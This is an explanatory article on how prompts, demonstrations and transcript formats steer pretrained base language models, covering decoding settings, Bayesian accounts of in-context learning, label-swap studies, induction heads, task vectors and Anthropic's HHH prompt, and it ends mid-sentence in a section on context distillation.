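# Prompting pretrained language models with demonstrations and conversation formats, and why the results are hard to predict

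## What does a prompt do to a pretrained model?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every piece of text that could come next. During pretraining, developers run the network over an enormous collection of web pages, books, code and forum threads, and adjust it each time to give a little more probability to the piece that actually came next. The result is a base model, which has been trained only to continue text. The chat products most people know run on an instruct model, which is a base model trained further on instructions and conversations so that it replies to questions.

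A base model can do much of an instruct model's work if given the right text to continue. That text, called the prompt, may contain a few worked examples of a task or the opening of a transcript in which an assistant helps a person. Prompting requires no further training, and in 2020 and 2021 it was the usual way to use GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time. It is also erratic. The same model can produce good work from one prompt and nonsense from another that a human reader would consider equivalent. An explanation of why prompting works and why it is erratic starts with the arithmetic of next-token prediction.

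### One probability for each token

Tokens are common words, fragments of rarer words, punctuation marks and line breaks. GPT-4 has a vocabulary of 100,277 tokens, according to Andrej Karpathy's talk *Deep Dive into LLMs like ChatGPT*. Given a window of text, such a network outputs 100,277 probabilities, one for each possible next token, which add up to one. Training slightly changes the network's weights (its billions of adjustable numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually followed and lower the others. Training minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the average of −log *p* over the tokens that occurred, where *p* is the probability the model gave each one. The loss is therefore large wherever the model gave a small probability to the token that occurred.

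Probabilities for single tokens are enough to give a probability to a whole text. By the chain rule of probability,

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

The probability of an answer is exactly the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. If a model gives the first token of a two-token answer a probability of 0.6, and the second a probability of 0.5 once the first is in place, the whole answer has a probability of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

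A prompt fixes the front part of the text. Call the prompt *x*, the continuation *y*, and the weights θ:

$$P_\theta(y\mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{k}P_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1}).$$

Rewriting the prompt changes the input *x* but not the weights θ. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, stresses that the worked examples in its prompts serve as conditioning and do not change the weights. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) makes the same point about assistant transcripts. The prompted model is still a predictive model, but the most likely continuations are now helpful replies. "Conditioning" has its usual meaning from probability, as when the chance of rain is higher given a falling barometer. The effect ends with the prompt, and the model processes the next user's text with the same weights.

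In the formula, each generated token becomes part of the text that the next one depends on, so the opening of a continuation strongly affects what follows. If a continuation begins with a second question, a third becomes more likely and an answer less likely.

Instruction fine-tuning, unlike prompting, changes the model's weights θ. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* (2024) defines it as adapting the weights on instructions paired with responses, so that the model gives relevant and helpful answers to queries. The tuned model still computes its output in the same way, one token at a time. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that the extra training for InstructGPT, the instruct version of GPT-3, used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. OpenAI argued from this that the training mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already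 had but that were difficult to bring out with prompts. The small share isn't conclusive evidence, since a little training can still teach a model something new. If OpenAI is roughly right, though, a good enough prompt might produce much of the same behaviour without changing the weights.

### One request, three prompts

The same announcement has a well-known picture of what a base model does with a bare request. The prompt was "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." In the sample that OpenAI printed, GPT-3 went on with more requests of the same kind: explain gravity to a 6 year old, then relativity, then the big bang, then evolution. It never got to the moon. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Jan Leike, who headed alignment research at OpenAI, put this down to GPT-3 continuing the prompt as if it were text on a random webpage. (Axios's own summary has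 GPT-3 explaining those other theories. The printed sample is odder than that, a list of requests with no explanation in it.)

Following a question with more questions is reasonable on a webpage. Han (2023), in *In-Context Alignment*, points out that pages in the pretraining data often list related questions together with no answer nearby. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (2025) gives the same explanation. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (2023) lists four patterns in untuned models: they repeat the question, add further questions, supply extra context around it, or answer it in a way that people find incoherent or unhelpful.

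The table below shows the moon request in different contexts. The top row is OpenAI's sample, and the others give the kind of text a capable base model would plausibly produce.

| What the model receives | What such text usually belongs to | Continuation |
|---|---|---|
| The request alone | A list of exercises or essay topics | More requests, on gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution |
| Two children's questions with short answers, then the request, then an answer label with nothing after it | A page of questions and answers | Two plain sentences about astronauts, a rocket and footprints in the dust, followed by a new question and its answer |
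| A line announcing a conversation with a helpful AI assistant, one finished exchange, the request, then the assistant's label | A chat log or an interview | A friendly explanation, perhaps with an offer to say more, followed by the person's next message |

The weights, and whatever information they contain about the moon landing, are the same in every row. The rows differ in the kind of document the request appears in, which changes what text is likely to come next.

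Karpathy demonstrates this with Llama 3.1 405B, a very large base model that Meta released alongside its instruct version. Given only "What is 2+2?", the base model continues the text without answering and may drift into philosophy. Given the first line of a list of Paris landmarks, it fills in the list. Given ten English words paired with their Korean translations, followed by an eleventh English word, it continues the pattern. Given an invented conversation between a person and an AI assistant, it writes the assistant's next reply. With 405 billion weights, the model has surely learned what 2+2 is, but the question alone does not make "4" the likely next text.

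### Labels, rules and where to stop

Each answered question in the children's list is a demonstration, which is a worked example with an input and the desired output. Brown and colleagues established the terms people still use. A zero-shot prompt has an instruction and no demonstrations, a one-shot prompt has one demonstration, and a few-shot prompt has several. GPT-3's few-shot prompts typically had 10 to 100 demonstrations, because that was how many fit in its 2,048-token window. Only one or two line breaks separated the demonstrations.

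The transcript prompt relies on a chat template, which is fixed markup that labels who is speaking. The prompt often begins with a system prompt, a passage that describes the assistant and its rules. For a base model, this passage is the opening of a document and has no special authority. It works to the extent that documents that open with such a description tend to continue in keeping with it.

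Both of the useful continuations in the table continue past the answer. Nothing in pretraining reserves one speaker in a transcript for the user, so a base model will write both sides until something stops it. Instruct models are designed to write only one side. OpenAI (2024) notes in its specification of how its models should behave that language models can continue any input, but that its own models have been fine-tuned on conversations in which they play a single participant, the assistant.

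With a base model, the surrounding software has to end the reply. It usually stops generation as soon as a particular sequence of characters, called a stop string, appears. In Han's set-up, which is typical, "Question:" introduces every request and "Here's an example answer:" introduces every response. Generation ends when the model starts a new line with "Question:", emits the special token that marks the end of a text, or reaches 1,000 tokens in its response.

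Plain-text labels can be ambiguous because they can also appear in the text itself. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* gives the example of a user who asks how the delimiter "User:" is typically used in model training. The question contains the label that is supposed to mark where a question begins. Stop strings fail in the same way. If "Question:" is the stop string, an answer that needs a line beginning with it will end early. Developers of instruct models avoid most of this with special tokens that never occur in ordinary writing. Karpathy describes the scheme for GPT-4o, where one token opens a message, another separates the speaker's role from the content, and another closes the message. But these tokens first appear after pretraining, so a base model trained without them hasn't learned what tends to follow them. Anyone prompting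 such a model is usually better off with labels from ordinary writing, despite the ambiguity.

### From probabilities to text

A list of probabilities is not yet a sentence. Something has to pick a token, add it to the text and run the network again, and the settings of this step are the decoding parameters. The network's raw output is a score *z* for each token, called a logit. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities, with a temperature *T* that controls how sharp they are:

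$$p_i=\frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}.$$

At a temperature of 1, three candidate tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At 0.7, the value that Han used, the probability of the most likely token rises to 0.77 and that of the least likely falls to 0.04. At 2, the probabilities are closer together, at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. Early users of GPT-3 often set the temperature high for fiction and low for questions with one right answer.

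As *T* approaches zero, sampling turns into greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning* uses greedy decoding to see when a response that follows the instruction is the locally most likely continuation. This continuation may not be the most likely overall. Suppose one token has probability 0.6 and its most likely successor has 0.3, while another token has 0.4 and a successor with 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first path, with a joint probability of 0.18, and misses the second, with 0.36. For free-form answers, Brown and colleagues used beam search, which keeps several partial continuations at once (four in their case) and so finds some of the more likely sequences that greedy decoding misses.

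Before drawing a token, top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least *p*, discards the rest and rescales the remaining probabilities. With the three tokens above, a temperature of 1 and *p* = 0.9, the top two add up to 0.91, so the third is discarded. This cuts off the long tail of the vocabulary, where each token is improbable but there are so many that sampling a long text will eventually produce a bad one.

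A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared, because base models can fall into loops. In one common version, the program divides a positive logit by a number slightly above 1. A penalty of 1.2 lowers the logit of the leading token above from 2 to about 1.67, and its probability from 0.67 to about 0.59. If the program also counts the tokens in the prompt, it penalises the labels and line breaks that the model has to reproduce to follow the format of the demonstrations.

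The same prompt can look good under one configuration of these settings and poor under another, even though the settings change neither the weights nor the prompt. A claim about what a model does with a prompt is therefore incomplete without the settings.

It is also possible to leave generation out altogether. For multiple-choice tasks Brown and colleagues had the model produce nothing: they attached each possible answer to the prompt, computed its probability with the chain rule, and took the highest. This needs some care. Every extra token multiplies in another factor below 1, so long answers lose to short ones for no good reason, and on most tasks the comparison was therefore per token. Some answers are also likely in almost any setting. On three datasets, where it helped on development data, Brown and colleagues corrected for this by dividing by the answer's probability after a neutral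 cue such as "Answer:",

$$\frac{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt})}{P(\text{answer}\mid\text{neutral cue})},$$

which measures how much the prompt raises the answer above its general popularity. For yes-or-no tasks they gave the options meaningful names, "True" and "False" rather than 1 and 0.

A model can look quite different when it is scored on a fixed list of answers than when it generates text. Scoring always yields one of the listed answers, even if the model would have continued the prompt with another question. GPT-3 might well rank a correct account of the moon landing above a wrong one, yet produce a list of homework topics when generating text. A good multiple-choice score is evidence of what the model has learned, but only weak evidence that users would see that knowledge in its output.

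### The first users

GPT-3's first outside users worked out much of this by trial and error in the summer of 2020. Some had access to OpenAI's test service, and others used the model through the game AI Dungeon. The history *2019: A.I. Dungeon* describes the game as a text adventure by Nick Walton that launched in April 2019 as a web interface to a GPT model. The player typed an action and the model continued the story. In 2020, paying customers got a version built on GPT-3. Players could write their own opening scenario, and some set up a conversation between a human and a friendly, very helpful AI instead of an adventure.

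In an email published in Marginal Revolution's *GPT-3, etc* (July 2020), a reader passes on one player's report that AI Dungeon had written code and poetry, acted as a pharmacology tutor, and translated between English, French and Chinese, on a subscription of about $6 a week. The reader adds "if the author is to be believed", which seems a fair caveat for a selection of somebody's best results. Others used plainer prompts. The one saved in skybrian's *GPT3 (AI Dungeon) on the Titanic* (2020) consists of short questions and answers about who was president in 1982, who Bilbo Baggins is, and what 2 + 3 is. These dialogues don't quite show how a base model behaves, because the game's version of GPT-3 had also been fine-tuned on adventure text.

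In *GPT-3: Using Fiction to Demonstrate How Prompts Impact Output Quality*, an early user argues that if GPT-3 fails at a task, the failure proves only that the prompt didn't work. The user ran four slightly different story prompts five times each, and warns that such small differences can radically change output quality. Twenty story openings are thin evidence, but the point about failure is logically sound. It is also a little too convenient, since anyone can defend any claimed ability by saying that nobody has found the right prompt yet.

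In January 2022, OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its service, and most users since then have not needed to make a question look like part of a webpage. Karpathy notes that few companies release their base models. In 2026, the people who still prompt base models are largely researchers who want to see what a model learns from pretraining alone. For instance, Marks and colleagues print a passage in which the base model of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 continues a story about two former coworkers competing for the same job.

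## How do demonstrations tell a model what to do?

Demonstrations raise a base model's scores a lot on some tasks and hardly at all on others. Brown and colleagues measured this effect for GPT-3, drawing the demonstrations for each test item at random from other examples of the task. The table gives the percentage accuracy on four of their tasks.

| Task | Zero-shot | One-shot | Few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
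| Recover a word that has a random symbol between its letters | 8.3 | 45.4 | 67.2 |
| WebQuestions: answer factual questions from memory | 14.4 | 25.3 | 41.5 |
| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | 76.2 | 72.5 | 86.4 |
| HellaSwag: pick the best ending for a story or set of instructions | 78.9 | 78.1 | 79.3 |

A demonstration about one WebQuestions item doesn't contain the answer to another, so GPT-3 must already have had the facts behind most of the extra correct answers. Brown and colleagues suspect that the questions, or the style of their answers, were unfamiliar to the model, and that the demonstrations made up for this. The missing information is easier to identify in LAMBADA, where most passages can continue in many ways and nothing in the text indicates that the answer must be a single final word. Several example passages, each with a blank and a one-word filler, make this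 clear, though a single example gave worse results than none. HellaSwag requires little such clarification, because picking a likely ending is close to what a language model does anyway.

The symbol task may be different. GPT-3 could rarely do it without demonstrations, and strings like "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" are unlikely to appear in pretraining data, so Brown and colleagues argue that the model seems to learn the task from the prompt. This inference is shaky, because a zero-shot failure may only mean that the model did not identify the task, as with the moon-landing request. In their discussion of limitations, they are more cautious and describe a spectrum from recognising a task learned in pretraining to learning a skill from scratch, with different tasks at different points.

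### Each demonstration is evidence about the task

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, start from the fact that documents are consistent. A page that begins with short biographies continues with them, so a network that predicts its text well must in effect infer what kind of page it is. They call this hidden property of a document its concept. A few-shot prompt triggers the same inference. For example, after "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3's most probable continuation of "Marie Curie was" is "Polish".

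If *t* stands for a candidate task, the probability of an answer *y* is

$$P(y\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_{t}P(y\mid t,\text{prompt})\,P(t\mid \text{prompt}).$$

This is an average over the possible tasks, weighted by each task's probability given the prompt. By Bayes' rule, that weight is proportional to the task's prior probability (how common such text is) times the probability of the prompt given that task.

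Suppose a prompt pairs countries with cities, and the writer wants each country's largest city. There are two candidate tasks, largest cities with a prior of 0.2 and capitals with a prior of 0.8. The first demonstration is "Australia → Sydney". Such a line would be a mistake in a list of capitals, but people do make that mistake, so let it be just four times likelier in a list of largest cities. The odds start at 0.2 to 0.8, and each demonstration of this kind multiplies them by 4:

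$$\frac{P(\text{largest}\mid n\text{ demonstrations})}{P(\text{capital}\mid n\text{ demonstrations})}=\frac{0.2}{0.8}\times 4^{n}.$$

The odds of the intended task are 1 after one demonstration, 4 after two and 16 after three, so its probability rises from 0.20 to 0.50, 0.80 and 0.94. If the prompt ends with "USA →", and "New York" has a probability of 0.9 in a list of largest cities and 0.1 in a list of capitals, the probability of "New York" rises from 0.26 to 0.50, 0.74 and 0.85.

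A demonstration helps only if it is more likely under the intended task than under the alternatives. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Demonstrations, CoT, and Prompting*, give "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA →" as an example of a bad prompt. Tokyo and Paris are each both the capital and the largest city. If the intended task is to name the largest city, these demonstrations multiply its odds by about 1, and adding more like them leaves its probability at 0.2. "Australia → Sydney" and "Turkey → Istanbul" separate the two tasks because each city is its country's largest but not its capital.

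An instruction works as evidence in the same way. Tong and colleagues prove that, in general, the influence of a prompt's template shrinks exponentially as demonstrations are added. In the example, a misleading instruction that is four times as likely to appear with a list of capitals as with the intended task cancels exactly one demonstration. It lowers the probability of the intended task from 0.50 to 0.20 after one demonstration, but only from 0.996 to 0.985 after five. However, the influence need not fade if every demonstration comes with a different wrong instruction.

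Real prompts differ from this calculation because they contain improbable text wherever two demonstrations join. On a biography page, "German" is usually followed by an occupation and almost never by "Mahatma Gandhi". Xie and colleagues treat these joins as a source of error and prove that, if the evidence inside each demonstration outweighs this error, the prediction becomes as good as it can be with enough demonstrations. In their proof, the prompt's probability under a wrong task, relative to the right one, is exp(*n·r*), which approaches zero as the number of demonstrations *n* grows if *r* converges to a negative value. In the city example, *r* is −ln 4, or about −1.39. Longer demonstrations make the condition easier to meet because all of their text, including the inputs, counts as evidence.

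To test the theory, Xie and colleagues generated about 10 million tokens of artificial text from five concepts and trained small models on it. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. Demonstrations did not help a model trained on text from a single concept, since its training had never required it to infer one. They also failed when the prompts came from concepts that were not in the training text. That would be a serious limitation in real models, but it may not always apply to them. The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) describes later work in which transformers behaved like a Bayesian predictor and still generalised to classes of function absent from pretraining.

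There is also evidence that language models aren't Bayesian at all. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites work showing that they violate the martingale property, which holds when a learner's current prediction equals the average of the predictions it would make after one more example. A Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the examples carries no information. The violation counts against the simple calculation above, in which order cannot matter. It is less clearly a problem for Xie and colleagues, because successive demonstrations are not independent in their theory, and reordering the same four demonstrations changed their trained models' accuracy by 10 to 40 points. The calculation is probably best used to judge which demonstrations help, not to predict actual probabilities.

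### When the labels are wrong

Replacing the labels in demonstrations with random ones lowers a model's scores only slightly, which suggests that demonstrations don't work mainly by teaching the model which answer goes with which input. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, using 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets and six models with 774 million to 175 billion weights. Five of the models, including GPT-3, were base models. A prompt normally had 16 demonstrations. In the altered version, each label was drawn at random from the task's list of labels, so a positive film review might be labeled "negative". Scores fell by 0 to 5 points, with an average of 2.6 for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice.

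Other changes hurt performance more. Replacing the inputs with sentences from an unrelated collection of text lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered scores by 5 to 16 points when the model had to predict the label from the input. Demonstrations with only inputs or only labels worked about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. Min and colleagues conclude that demonstrations mostly specify the kind of input, the possible answers and the layout of the text. On this view, the model has already learned in pretraining to associate a warm review with the word "positive".

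This fits the Bayesian account quite well. A list of film reviews, each followed by "positive" or "negative", is far more likely to come from a sentiment task than from anything else, even if half the labels are wrong. But the result is weaker than it sounds. With two labels, a randomly chosen one is right half the time. When every label was wrong, the classification score of GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights, fell by nearly 10 points. On one dataset of financial news, random labels lowered its score by nearly 14 points. Even with correct labels, several models barely beat guessing on many of the classification datasets, so random labels could not lower their scores much.

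Later work found larger effects. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) compared correct labels with swapped ones on LLaMA and Falcon models, averaging over 100 runs. When a model beat guessing with correct labels, it usually performed significantly worse with swapped ones. Min and colleagues used only tasks with fixed options, so their result does not show what happens when an assistant-style prompt pairs questions with mismatched answers.

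Random labels are also a poor test of whether a model *can* learn a new pairing, because they contain no pairing to learn. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, used labels that were wrong in a consistent way. Recognising a task and learning a pairing then lead to different results:

| Labels in the demonstrations | If the model only recognises the task | If the model learns the pairing |
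|---|---|---|
| Swapped throughout, so good reviews are "negative" | Accuracy stays high | Accuracy falls below 50% |
| Meaningless, such as "foo" and "bar" | Accuracy is near chance | Accuracy stays high |

Accuracy in the top row means agreement with the ordinary labels, so a model that followed the swap perfectly would score 0%. The prompts had 16 demonstrations per label, and the test had 100 items per dataset.

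Swapping the labels hardly changed the accuracy of small models, but it reduced that of text-davinci-002, an instruct model from the InstructGPT family, from 90.3% to 22.5%. Among base models, Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, while GPT-3 fell only to about chance. Using "foo" and "bar" as labels reduced accuracy a lot in small models and very little in large ones. On one dataset, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, only the largest PaLM model, with 540 billion weights, did better than chance.

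Lu and colleagues also tried a task whose inputs contained no words that could hint at the label. Each input was a list of 16 random whole numbers, and a hidden linear rule determined its label. The largest model in OpenAI's Codex family beat guessing by 19 points, and the smaller ones by no more than 9. Large models can therefore learn from the prompt how inputs are paired with labels, at least roughly.

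The paper attributes the ability to size. Larger models in the same family followed the demonstrations more closely, but the paper counts GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights, as "small" because it behaved like the small models. This makes the claim partly circular, and differences in training may also play a part. Instruction tuning had a mixed effect. The tuned version of the 8-billion-weight PaLM beat the base version by 9.6 points with meaningless labels, but none of the tuned PaLM models fell below chance with swapped labels, because they kept to the labels' usual meanings more than the base models did.

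Recognising a task and learning one may be less separate than they appear in the table. In Bayesian terms, swapped sentiment labels can be a task with a very low but nonzero prior probability. If each demonstration is four times as likely under swapped labels as under the usual ones, ten demonstrations are enough to offset odds of a million to one against the swap. A model that gives some prior probability to many strange tasks could therefore appear to learn a new task when it is only selecting one of these. Random labels don't consistently favour either labelling, so the usual one remains more probable.

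### Copying what came next last time

The Bayesian account describes what a model computes, but not which parts of the network compute it. Almost all current language models are transformers, which keep a vector (a list of numbers) for each token in the text and update it at each layer. Attention heads are the components that bring information from earlier tokens into a later token's vector. GPT-3 has 96 layers with 96 heads in each.

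*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes a pair of attention heads that together continue repeated patterns. If a text contains the invented words "blick vone" and "blick" appears again later, these heads make the model more likely to predict "vone" next.

1. A head in an early layer copies information about each token into the vector of the token after it. The vector for "vone" now records that "blick" came before it.
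2. At the second "blick", a head in a later layer looks for vectors that record a preceding "blick", and finds "vone".
3. This second head, called the induction head, copies "vone" forward and raises its logit, so "vone" becomes more likely as the next token.

The rule doesn't depend on what the two words are, so it works for words that never occurred in pretraining. Olsson and colleagues propose that in large models, similar heads also match tokens that are alike but not identical. Given a new review, these heads would raise the probability of the label that followed similar reviews earlier in the prompt. This would be a natural way for a model to learn the labels "foo" and "bar".

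Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers and ran more than 50,000 trials in which they switched off single heads. Induction heads form during a short stage early in training, when in-context learning also improves sharply. Changes to the network's design that shift one of these events also shift the other. Switching off induction heads in small models greatly reduces in-context learning. They acknowledge that their evidence for large models is mainly correlational. They also measure in-context learning by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is not the same as solving a task from demonstrations.

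*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) adds a more direct test on pretrained models. The experiment zeroed the output of every induction head while the models predicted artificial token sequences. Models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights dropped to chance. A model with 3 billion weights did much worse but stayed above chance, so it must have had some other way of using the sequence. Zeroing the same number of other heads made little difference. These sequences are well suited to induction heads, so the result may not extend to ordinary few-shot tasks.

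In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) studied how induction heads form in a modified transformer trained on a minimal task. They proved that training moves the weights within only 19 dimensions, and found in experiments that 3 of these account for the emergence of an induction head. The training time before the head appears grows with the square of the context length. These results explain how the simplest kind of head forms, but not the looser matching that Olsson and colleagues' explanation of large models relies on.

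Copying can't be the whole explanation. In Karpathy's list of English words and their Korean translations, the Korean word the model had to supply was nowhere in the prompt. Attention heads may not even be necessary, since LSTMs, an older type of network without them, learned from demonstrations better than transformers did on Xie and colleagues' artificial text.

### A task in a single vector

For tasks like translation, a network has to get from the demonstrations to a procedure stored in its weights. In 2023 two papers reported that a single vector can carry much of what is needed. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (2023) called it a task vector. *Everything Everywhere All at Once* (2024) applies the method to tasks such as copying the first of two numbers, where the prompt contains lines like "37@52=37". It works as follows:

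1. Collect 100 prompts, each with 60 demonstrations of the task and an unanswered final line.
2. Run the model on them, record the vector at the last "=" in a chosen layer, and combine the 100 results into one vector.
3. Give the model a new line with no demonstrations, such as "18@64=", and put the combined vector in place of the one at "=" in the same layer.
4. Let the model finish, and check the answer on 100 different lines. Repeat for every layer and keep the layer that works best.

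*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts the vector as successfully formed if a model given the vector in place of the demonstrations does clearly better than with a plain zero-shot prompt, and nearly as well as with the demonstrations. The vector must come from a prompt that does not contain the test question, since it could otherwise carry the answer.

*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (2023) built its vectors from the attention heads whose outputs have the largest causal effect on the answer. The method averages each selected head's output at the last token over many few-shot prompts, sums these averages, and adds the result to the model's internal vector on a new prompt. *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) used 100 heads in each of two Llama 2 models, and adapted the procedure to find 100 in each of three newer Llama models.

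A function vector has the strongest effect in the largest models, but almost no effect when added at a late layer. It seems that the later layers carry out the task and need to receive the vector first, since a vector that simply contained the answer should work at a late layer too. *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* also rules out the explanation that the vector just boosts a set of words, and concludes that it refers to a function, much as a program's name refers to its code.

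This looks more like recognising a task than learning one, because a vector that refers to a function only works if the weights already contain that function. It is less clear how a vector could represent a pairing the model has never encountered. It is also unclear how the network builds the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) calls the mechanism poorly understood and conjectures that a task vector acts as a single example formed from a linear combination of the demonstrations. It also reports that combining vectors from several layers and several demonstrations improves results, so a single vector probably doesn't capture everything about the task.

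*Learning without training* (2025) proposes a different mechanism. It argues that a prompt has the same effect on a transformer as a small change to its weights, although the stored weights stay as they are. The algebra behind this kind of equivalence is short. Let *a* be the vector that reaches a layer with weight matrix *W* when the prompt has only a question, and let demonstrations change it to *a + d*. Then

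$$W(a+d)=\left(W+\frac{(Wd)\,a^{\top}}{\lVert a\rVert^{2}}\right)a.$$

The left side is the original layer applied to the question with demonstrations, and the right side is an altered layer applied to the question alone. The alteration is a rank-1 matrix, the product of one column and one row, which is the simplest kind of change to a weight matrix. In this precise sense, a prompt can resemble fine-tuning. But the equation holds for any *d*, including one from useless or misleading demonstrations, so it can't explain why good demonstrations produce a *d* that makes the right answer more likely.

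## How does a written conversation make a base model act as an assistant?

A few demonstrations can specify a single task, but an assistant has to handle requests that nobody anticipated. A prompt for an assistant therefore has to convey a way of behaving, and people usually write it as a transcript. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) made an early and unusually thorough study of such a prompt in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They worked at Anthropic, which later released Claude, and wanted a model that was helpful, honest and harmless (HHH).

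### Fourteen invented conversations

The prompt consists of a short description of an AI assistant followed by 14 made-up conversations, about 4,600 words in all. Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan wrote it ad hoc, before any of the tests existed. Each turn opens with "Human:" or "Assistant:", and a row of dashes separates the conversations. The software appends "Human:", the user's message and "Assistant:", and the model continues the text. The software ends the reply when the model writes "Human:", which is the stop string.

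The full text is on GitHub, where jareddk posted it as *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*. Its topics include salt in pasta water, nested Python dictionaries and a friend's unruly child. In one conversation, a person with a mild symptom doesn't want to wait for hours in an emergency room. "What's happening is tingling in my left hand," the person writes. The assistant replies, "Got it. How long has this been going on?" and the person says three weeks. The assistant goes through a list of emergency symptoms, finds that the person has none of them, and suggests an urgent care appointment.

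The topics change from one conversation to the next, but the assistant keeps the same habits: it asks what the person means, admits doubt and offers to redo its work. A new conversation in the same document will probably show these habits too, whatever it is about. A model that continues the document may also repeat the kinds of mistakes it contains. Askell and colleagues describe their invented assistant as always polite, helpful and accurate, but it writes a Python loop that begins with a capital "For", which Python rejects. It also fails to correct a false remark that Thomas Jefferson wrote most of the Constitution.

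### What the prompt changed at each size

Askell and colleagues tried the prompt on models with 13 million to 52 billion weights. Its effect depended heavily on size:

| Test | Smaller models | The two largest models (13 and 52 billion weights) |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer the better of two replies, on about 200 pairs | Prompt helps | Prompt helps more |
| Write Python functions (models with extra training on code) | Clearly worse with the prompt | Better with the prompt |
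| LAMBADA: supply the last word of a passage | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Continue a toxic opening | Smaller drop in toxicity | Larger drop in toxicity |

Askell and colleagues wrote the 200 pairs themselves, about 50 each for helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and a miscellaneous category. They scored a reply by how much the query raised its probability, much like the correction Brown and colleagues used for GPT-3. The models did best on honesty, which the researchers call a bit ironic because the same models made things up when people talked to them.

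Two of the results in the table are hard to attribute to the 14 conversations alone. In the toxicity test, the unprompted model received only the beginning of a sentence, while the prompted model received it inside a request to complete it with "something non-toxic". Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from the request. In the coding test, the prompted assistant's reply began with a claim that it had tested the function and knew it was correct. Code that follows such a claim is probably better than average, and larger models may have made more use of that pattern.

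Contractors also chatted with pairs of models, all given the prompt, and picked the more helpful and honest reply in about 6,000 comparisons. Against the 52-billion-weight model, the 200-million-weight model won 16% of the time, the 800-million model 25%, the 3-billion model 34% and the 13-billion model 45%. Askell and colleagues doubt that the two largest models were so close, and suspect that contractors with an incentive to finish quickly missed the difference.

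A prompt with only one conversation did surprisingly well, winning 44% of comparisons against the full 14-conversation prompt at 13 billion weights and 47% at 52 billion. One conversation may be nearly enough to establish what kind of document the model is continuing, so the other 13 may add little. But the contractors couldn't tell the two largest models apart, so they may have missed some of what the extra conversations add. The study didn't ask people to compare prompted and unprompted models, because an unprompted model would rarely keep to the dialogue format or produce the stop string.

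### Avoiding harm without seeing a refusal

None of the 14 conversations shows the assistant refusing a dangerous request or resisting manipulation. The prompt nevertheless raised scores on the harmlessness pairs, and the prompted models often avoided harmful behaviour in conversation. In Bayesian terms this isn't very mysterious. The sum over possible tasks in the previous section becomes a sum over possible characters *c*:

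$$P(y\mid \text{prompt})=\sum_{c}P(y\mid c,\text{prompt})\,P(c\mid \text{prompt}).$$

Suppose pretraining text contains considerate advisers, 90% of whom would decline to help with something dangerous, and careless ones, 40% of whom would. If a bare question-and-answer layout makes the probability of a considerate adviser 0.3, the chance of a refusal is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.55. If adding 14 conversations with a patient adviser raises that probability to 0.95, the chance of a refusal rises to about 0.88. This happens even if none of the conversations contains a refusal, because they make it more likely that the model will continue as the kind of character who would refuse.

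The jump is also smaller than it sounds. In one of the conversations, a person asks whether women should stay home and be housewives, and twice demands a straight answer. The assistant politely declines each time to give a moral verdict, and finally describes the United Nations' position on women's rights. The question isn't dangerous, but the exchange shows the assistant continuing to decline when pressed.

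### Moving the prompt into the weights

The models in this study could process 8,192 tokens at a time, and the prompt left room for only about 1,500. The software also had to process the prompt again for every conversation, unless it stored the intermediate results. Fine-tuning the model on the text of the prompt would avoid these problems, but it teaches the model something different. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its prompt predicts 64 next, while a model fine-tuned on the list learns to predict similar lists, which doesn't teach it to start at 64. Likewise, a model fine-tuned on the 14 conversations would predict more text on topics such as pasta and parenting, when the aim is for it to behave as though the conversations were in its prompt.

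Their alternative, context distillation, trains the model to give the same probabilities without the prompt as the original model gives with it. If *C* is the prompt, *X* is some other text, *p*₀ is the original model and *p*_θ is the one in training, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=D_{KL}\big(p_0(X\mid C)\,\|\,p_\theta(X)\big).$$

*D*_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. For the token at position *t* it is

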